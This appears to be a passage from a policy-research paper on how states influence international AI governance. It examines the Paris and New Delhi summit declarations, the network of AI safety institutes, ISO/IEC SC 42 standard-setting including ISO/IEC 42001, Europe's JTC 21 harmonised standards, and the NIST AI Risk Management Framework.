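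The statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, covers access for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and a new platform for public-interest AI. One short paragraph commends the safety work at the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the companies' commitments.

RUSI cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had demanded a text without references to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The published text omits existential risk, but it discusses the environment and mentions the UN General Assembly. Speakers at the summit's opening had already dismissed existential risk as science fiction, so the organisers probably did not mind leaving it out. The United States refused to sign, which CSIS attributes mainly to the text's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

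The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Britain also refused, because of concerns about national security and global governance. A spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity" on governance. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which all endorsed the Bletchley text, are also missing from the Paris list, though their absence may not mean they objected.

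Fifteen months after Bletchley, Britain could no longer get its main concern into the text of a summit in the series it had started. A British statute would probably not have prevented this, because France chose the agenda, and the EU, which had a statute, signed a text that barely addressed that concern.

### New Delhi: what the American refusal may have changed

India had no general AI law when it hosted the fourth summit, though it had published voluntary guidelines three months earlier. It wanted developing countries to have wider access to AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants also hoped to give countries other than the United States and China more say. The article found that the summit produced substantial investment but few binding commitments.

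The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Its section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises industry-led measures and a shared collection of testing tools. The declaration omits the UN, human rights, gender equality and diversity, all of which the Paris text included in some form. The United States and Britain endorsed it.

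The United States showed in Paris that it would refuse to sign, and the next host produced a declaration without the language it had objected to. This is the best evidence in the summit series that a refusal can change an international text, and it is the result that reversion-point theory predicts. The United States was resisting new rules and had no federal AI statute, so the case also fits the narrower claim that states need domestic rules only when they want to raise a standard.

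India might have written much the same declaration without American pressure. Its AI policy is voluntary, it values national sovereignty, and it wanted as many endorsements as possible. The draft that EU governments received on 10 February, published as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text, so governments had largely settled the wording before they met. Earlier drafts and the comments on them would show whether India removed anything to win over the United States.

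Switzerland, which also has no general AI law, will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: the opportunities of AI and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo.

### The network of institutes as a test of expertise

Britain turned its AI taskforce into the world's first AI safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, with £100 million of funding, far more than its American and EU counterparts had. *From Turing to Tomorrow* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had expected a government testing body to go wrong but found that it moved "as quickly as a tech startup". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that ten countries and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit to link such bodies. Their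 statement of intent covered shared evaluations, information about models and safety incidents, and the promotion of international standards.

The network began work in November 2024 with the United States as chair. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but did not join, while Kenya joined without signing. Britain now coordinates the network. Its members have tested models together and, in 2026, published the joint guidance that builds on NIST's work.

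Britain started this network and ended up coordinating it, although its institute has no authority over any developer. The institute had skilled staff, money and early access to models, and other governments wanted to learn from it. This supports the theories that credit influence to expertise and shared learning, and it counts against the view that only states with the power to punish can shape international texts.

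But the guidance concerns methods, and nobody has to follow it. The institutes have not agreed on how dangerous a model must be before a developer should hold it back. Their expertise also did not protect them from a change in politics. Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name days after the Paris summit, the United States did the same within months, and the network followed by the end of 2025. Governments with power over budgets decided what to call the scientific work, though the new names do not show that the work itself changed.

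### The UN and Shanghai

Countries that had little say at Bletchley prefer venues with wider membership. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, complained in Paris that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" and offered the United Nations as an alternative. The General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American opposition.

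Spain applies the AI Act and Costa Rica had no AI statute, but both were willing to broker a deal among all UN members. The panel may summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, so it does much the same job as Bengio's, with a broader mandate. The first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). A Swiss minister, Albert Rösti, spoke there for about forty countries that want human rights at the centre of AI governance. Almost every country belongs to the UN, but the United States opposed the panel, and the UN cannot make American developers cooperate with it.

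China proposed its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and founded it a year later. China has enforceable AI rules at home, as Bach and Newman's theory would require, but it presented the organisation as a way to share AI with developing countries. Countries could join for that reason regardless of how strictly China supervises its chatbots. The organisation is also so new that it has not yet set any standards that could show Chinese influence.

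### Companies and computing power

Some scholars trace influence over AI standards to companies rather than to governments' rules. Okolo and Raji argue that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set *de facto* standards because they control the infrastructure and lead the research. The United States alone has almost half of the world's data centres.

Much of the summit record fits this view. Company heads encouraged Sunak to take the lead, their staff sat in the Bletchley session on testing, and the Seoul commitments followed what three of the companies already did. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary from 2024, said that the big technology companies were "outspending our entire British state" on innovation and that ministers had to deal with them as they would with other countries. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that Britain may have held back its AI bill partly because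 it feared losing their investment. If so, Britain's closeness to the developers both helped it lead the summits and helped keep it from legislating.

The companies did not get everything they wanted, though. In Paris, developers had to present their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Computing power helps explain why other governments cared whether the United States signed, but it can't explain why the American position reversed between Seoul and Paris, since American companies led the industry at both times. That position depended on who had won the election.

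## What AI standards committees show

Diplomats can agree on a summit declaration in a few months. A standards committee takes years to agree on a text, but auditors can then check companies against it. Many countries on these committees have no AI statute, so the committees offer another test of whether a state needs one to shape the standards other countries use.

The main international committee on AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). ISO and IEC set it up in 2017 within their joint committee on information technology, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. By September 2025 it had 49 voting members and 26 observers, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). It had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way.

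### From proposal to vote

A national standards body typically starts a project in SC 42 by submitting a form and an outline and nominating an editor, often one of its own experts. The voting members usually have twelve weeks to decide. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting agree and at least five of them name experts to work on it. A working group then writes the text. At this stage its experts speak for themselves rather than for their countries, and the editor records what they agree on.

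At the enquiry stage, every national member of ISO and IEC has twelve weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, not counting abstentions. A shorter yes-or-no vote follows if the text still needs technical changes. If SC 42's 49 voting members all voted and nobody else did, it would take 13 votes against to stop a standard, so neither the United States nor China could stop one alone.

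ISO and IEC have just simplified these procedures with a single rulebook, in force from 5 October 2026, which replaces a common text and separate supplements for each organisation (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

### ISO/IEC 42001 from start to finish

Companies already used ISO standards to manage quality and information security when SC 42 met in Tokyo in October 2019. At that meeting, the committee set up an advisory group on a similar standard for AI. ISO requires a study to justify any new standard of this type, and the committee approved its study in April 2020. In October 2020 it approved a project plan for what became ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). A group led by Paul Cotton of Canada took on the work.

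The draft reached the enquiry stage two years later. The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, listed 2 January 2023 as the deadline for sending comments to the national standards body. The working group's final draft is dated 22 September 2023, and Genorma's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), a catalogue entry, gives 18 December as the publication date. The whole process took 50 months.

The standard describes how an organisation should set policies for its AI work, assess risks, check the results and improve. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives. Accredited auditors can certify a company, typically for three years with annual checks. But the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. It leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to laws, contracts and the company's own circumstances.

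Domestic AI law can't explain much of this standard's text. SC 42 approved the project six months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, although the EU had already said it planned a law. The British comment period closed about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the standard's structure also predates most of the public debate about advanced models.

It is harder to say which country had the most influence on the text. In the subtitle of *Using AI Responsibly* (2023), ANSI, the American member of ISO, credits the United States with leading the work, but the article's evidence is that ANSI runs the secretariat. ISO doesn't normally publish countries' votes or comments, so outsiders can't trace particular clauses to particular countries.

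Other countries adopted the finished standard quickly. India made it a national standard, unchanged, in July 2024, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024). India has no general AI law, so the standard spread there without a legal duty either where it was drafted or where it was adopted.

### Who leads the work

Wael William Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 since it began, and ISO lists his term as running through 2027. ANSI also runs the secretariat of the parent committee, and ANSI's nominee, Laura Lindsay, will chair that committee from 2027 to 2029, according to JSA's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026).

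The posts below these are spread more widely. The table counts the people who led SC 42's eleven working groups in September 2025 and two sets of project editors from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). For groups that SC 42 shares with other committees, it counts only SC 42's own leader.

| Country | Working groups led | Editorships renewed, October 2024 | Editors nominated for new proposals, October 2024 |
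|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| South Korea | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| India | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Canada | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Others | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 27 | 6 |

Ireland leads more SC 42 groups than any other country, though its market is tiny. It is bound by the AI Act, but David Filip, who leads the group on trustworthiness, was already leading that work in SC 42's early days, before the Act existed. The United States holds the chair and secretariat but few editorships, and it had none of the eleven that SC 42 renewed in October 2020. Büthe and Mattli's account of competing American standards bodies would predict the shortage of editors but not the US leadership posts.

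SC 42 says it has more than 800 experts, but there is no public count of them by country. The closest thing to a voting record is the list of objections in its meeting resolutions. In October 2024 SC 42 sent six new proposals to a ballot, all with editors from Asian countries. The United States and Britain each objected to four. Only the Japanese proposal, on cooperation between people and machines, met no objection.

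The objections seem to have had little effect. Britain and the United States opposed a proposal with a Chinese editor for a standard way to describe machine learning models. Australia and Germany joined them in opposing an Indian proposal on the quality of generative AI's output. A year later, SC 42 listed both subjects among its new areas of work. Six months earlier, the United States alone had objected to a Korean proposal on AI that uses few computing resources, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). That proposal also became a project. Running the secretariat evidently doesn't give a country a veto. These were fairly minor subjects, though, and the resolutions don't give reasons, so the United States may not have tried very hard.

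### China's role and its state support

China has less influence in SC 42 than its general rise in ISO would suggest. Barrett counted it third in leadership posts across ISO, but in SC 42 it leads one of the eleven working groups, on computing methods, and held two of the 27 renewed editorships. It has sometimes worked closely with the United States. In April 2024 the committee nominated one Chinese and one American expert as joint editors of a proposed standard on measuring AI performance, and recorded no objection.

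One Chinese contribution, ISO/IEC TS 8200, is directly about safety. It deals with the controllability of automated AI systems, meaning whether people can take over from a system or stop it. Its editor, Xiaoqi Cao, is Chinese, but an editor has to write down what the group agrees, so Cao's nationality doesn't show that the content is Chinese. SC 42 later defined the scope of its guidance on human oversight, under a Japanese editor, as an extension of that document. The extension shows how an early document can become the starting point for a later one. China's rules on public chatbots mostly concern content and had little to offer on this subject.

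In 2024 China's industry ministry and three other government bodies set a target of helping develop more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. Some local governments have paid companies up to 1 million yuan a year for leading the development of international standards. This support gives companies a reason to send people to meetings whether or not a Chinese law depends on the outcome.

Western governments have worried more about the International Telecommunication Union, whose members are governments. In 2021 the United States organised opposition there to proposed facial recognition standards favoured by Chinese companies, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Can the European Union Influence Global Standard-Setting in AI?*. The United States needed allies to block a text this way, and it had no federal law on facial recognition.

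### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has rejected global AI governance but not technical standards. When the Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute in June 2025, it told the institute to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the next month, complained that international bodies had proposed burdensome rules and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for surveillance.

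Officials have since tried to get American texts into the process sooner. In 2025 NIST began writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it can give to standards organisations as starting points. In February 2026 the renamed centre began an initiative on standards for AI agents, partly to strengthen American leadership in international bodies. Neither effort depends on a law binding developers. ANSI is a private organisation, so American participation in SC 42 can continue even under a president who dislikes international institutions.

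### Why Europe's standards are late

The European committee, JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, has a harder job than SC 42. Its harmonised standards support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the EU presentation to member states. They don't cover the general-purpose models that most concern AI safety researchers.

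The Commission asked for the standards in 2023, before legislators had settled the text of the AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported that the standards would miss their August 2025 deadline and arrive in 2026. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC adopted measures aimed at having the main texts ready by the last quarter of 2026. The measures also allow a standard to be published after a successful enquiry without the usual final vote.

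Adam Leon Smith, a British expert who leads an SC 42 group on testing, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, a schedule that was always tight and the standards organisations' limited resources. He adds that few European standards committees in recent memory have had as many members or as wide a mix of them, so consensus takes longer. Parts of the Act also had no counterpart in existing international work, so the experts had to write the standards for those parts from scratch.

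Some critics think the committee, JTC 21, isn't diverse enough. The European Ombudsman's inquiry followed a complaint about its mix of experts and its secrecy. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had counted the committee's members and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies. Companies outside the committee had trouble following its work. According to an article on the AI Standards Hub, people used to need inside access or had to search through fragments of minutes to learn the state of the drafts. Smaller firms had to prepare for standards that weren't yet final, a problem that *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) examines through interviews with 23 organisations, including Mistral.

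### What Europe borrows and what it writes itself

JTC 21 takes some texts from SC 42, writes others with it and produces the rest alone:

| Subject | Document in Europe | Who wrote or is writing it |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and terminology | EN ISO/IEC 22989 | SC 42 |
| AI management systems | prEN ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42 |
| Logging of events in AI systems | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | SC 42 and JTC 21 |
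| Functional safety | TS 22440 series | SC 42, an IEC committee and JTC 21 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | JTC 21 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | JTC 21 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | JTC 21 |

("prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

Comparing ISO/IEC 42001 with EN 18286 shows why borrowing international standards has limits. Both describe how a company should organise its AI work, but ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation as a whole, while the Act regulates each system that goes on the market. As Dhiman stresses, a voluntary certificate is no substitute for legal conformity. So JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for the Act's quality management duty. In September 2025 it also began adopting ISO/IEC 42001, according to *Information technology*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

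ISO/IEC 42001 came out more than two and a half years before the European standard. Being early was enough to get it adopted as a voluntary standard in Europe, but not to give it legal force as the basis for complying with the EU AI Act. The WTO's exception for unsuitable international standards leaves room for the EU to use its own standard instead.

Less work has moved from JTC 21 to SC 42 so far than in the other direction. The 1991 Vienna Agreement lets ISO and CEN develop a text together and vote on it in parallel. In October 2022, SC 42 set up a group to look for JTC 21 projects that the two committees could develop jointly. Two years later, SC 42 was asking the group whether to change its methods or disband. The business plan for 2025 reports cooperation on a considerable number of projects, and the logging standard covers a subject on which the Act imposes a duty. The European Commission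 and the European Parliament have liaison status with SC 42, which gives them access but no vote.

None of the new projects in the same plan is based on Europe's drafts on quality or risk management. Those drafts closely follow the articles of an EU law, which makes them useful in Europe but awkward for a country without that law. This is a version of Young's argument that strict domestic rules can be a handicap in international committees. But the first of these drafts became final only in July 2026, so other countries have had little time to consider it.

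### The NIST framework as a counter-case

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework fits less well with the claim that influence requires domestic rules. A 2020 law required NIST to write the framework, which it released on 26 January 2023. No federal law requires developers to follow it, and NIST does not certify compliance. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A companion profile on generative AI, released in July 2024, covers twelve risks and suggests more than 200 actions.

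Several kinds of evidence show how widely others refer to it:

| Where | How the framework appears |
|---|---|
| US federal government | Agencies cite it, and buyers increasingly treat it as an expected baseline |
| Colorado | The 2024 AI law let companies use compliance with it, or with ISO/IEC 42001, as part of a legal defence, but the state repealed that law in 2026 |
| Texas | A law in force since January 2026 offers a similar defence |
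| Singapore and Japan | Official documents match its parts to their own voluntary schemes |
| AI safety institutes | The network's first joint guidance builds on another NIST publication |

These references are easier to find than evidence that companies use the framework. Nobody keeps a register of the companies that follow it, so there is no reliable count. A table that matches the framework to Japan's guidelines can help a company that uses both, but neither government has to change its rules to publish one. Dhiman argues that such tables can mislead, because they make a binding law, a voluntary framework and a certifiable standard look interchangeable.

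It is also unclear how much the framework influenced ISO/IEC 42001. The framework's final version came out more than three weeks after the British comment period on the ISO draft had closed. NIST had published drafts of the framework in 2022, so its ideas could have reached SC 42 before then, but SC 42's ideas could also have influenced NIST. The institutes' joint guidance is clearer evidence of American influence.

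NIST's influence may come partly from the size of the American market and the companies based there. An equally good voluntary framework from a small country would probably have had fewer readers. But market size doesn't explain why people chose this American text over others. Its lack of legal force may have helped. A foreign agency can borrow from it without importing American law, and the framework has survived changes that would have undone a regulation. It outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which had promoted it, and the Colorado law that cited it. The AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but did not direct NIST to withdraw it.

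### What AI safety institutes have contributed

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper, argues that the institutes are well placed to help write standards. They have their own technical staff, they already cooperate across borders, and as government bodies they can bring companies and researchers together. They might also compensate for some of ISO's weaknesses. ISO is slow to produce standards, puts most of them behind a paywall, and usually goes five years between revisions.

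The paper compares three groups of countries that could write standards together:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| United States and China, perhaps with those signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
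| Broad membership, as in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The first row is closest to what happened because the network's members are mostly wealthy allies, but the network lacks the thresholds that the paper described as suitable for them. The ratings are the paper's judgements, and it describes the institutes' role in standard-setting as fairly limited up to August 2024.

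Since then, they have had more success outside the formal committees than inside them. The network published its guidance on evaluations without going through ISO. SC 42's liaison organisations include the OECD, UNESCO and MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, but not the network or any of its institutes. Staff from the institutes can still join through national delegations, but there is no public list of experts, so it is impossible to say how many do.

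The OECD has no vote in SC 42, but the committee accepted a project it proposed and nominated an OECD employee, Eric Sutherland, to edit a proposed standard on healthcare terms. The institutes could try the same with their work on testing dangerous capabilities, a subject SC 42 has barely touched. The committee's working group on computing methods lists a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) among its ideas for five or more years ahead.

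### Legal duty, expertise or an early start

Starting early best explains whose text SC 42 adopts. Work on ISO/IEC 42001 and the controllability standard began before any major power had a general AI law, and later documents build on both. Most proposals go forward once a country has prepared an outline and found enough partners, even if the United States objects. NIST's zero drafts suggest that American officials have reached a similar conclusion.

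The effect of expertise is hard to separate from that of an early start, because a country needs capable people to write a first draft. The NIST framework is the best sign that expertise matters on its own. Several standards and guidelines on AI risk were available by 2023, but governments still found it useful to refer to NIST's.

Legal duty explains which subjects European experts work on and which texts companies have a strong reason to follow. It also gave JTC 21 deadlines that the committee couldn't meet. There is little evidence yet that legal duty gets a state's text adopted abroad, but the EU's first harmonised AI standard is only a few months old. ISO would normally review ISO/IEC 42001 in 2028. If SC 42 then adopts substantial parts of EN 18286, the case that legal duty has this effect will be much stronger.
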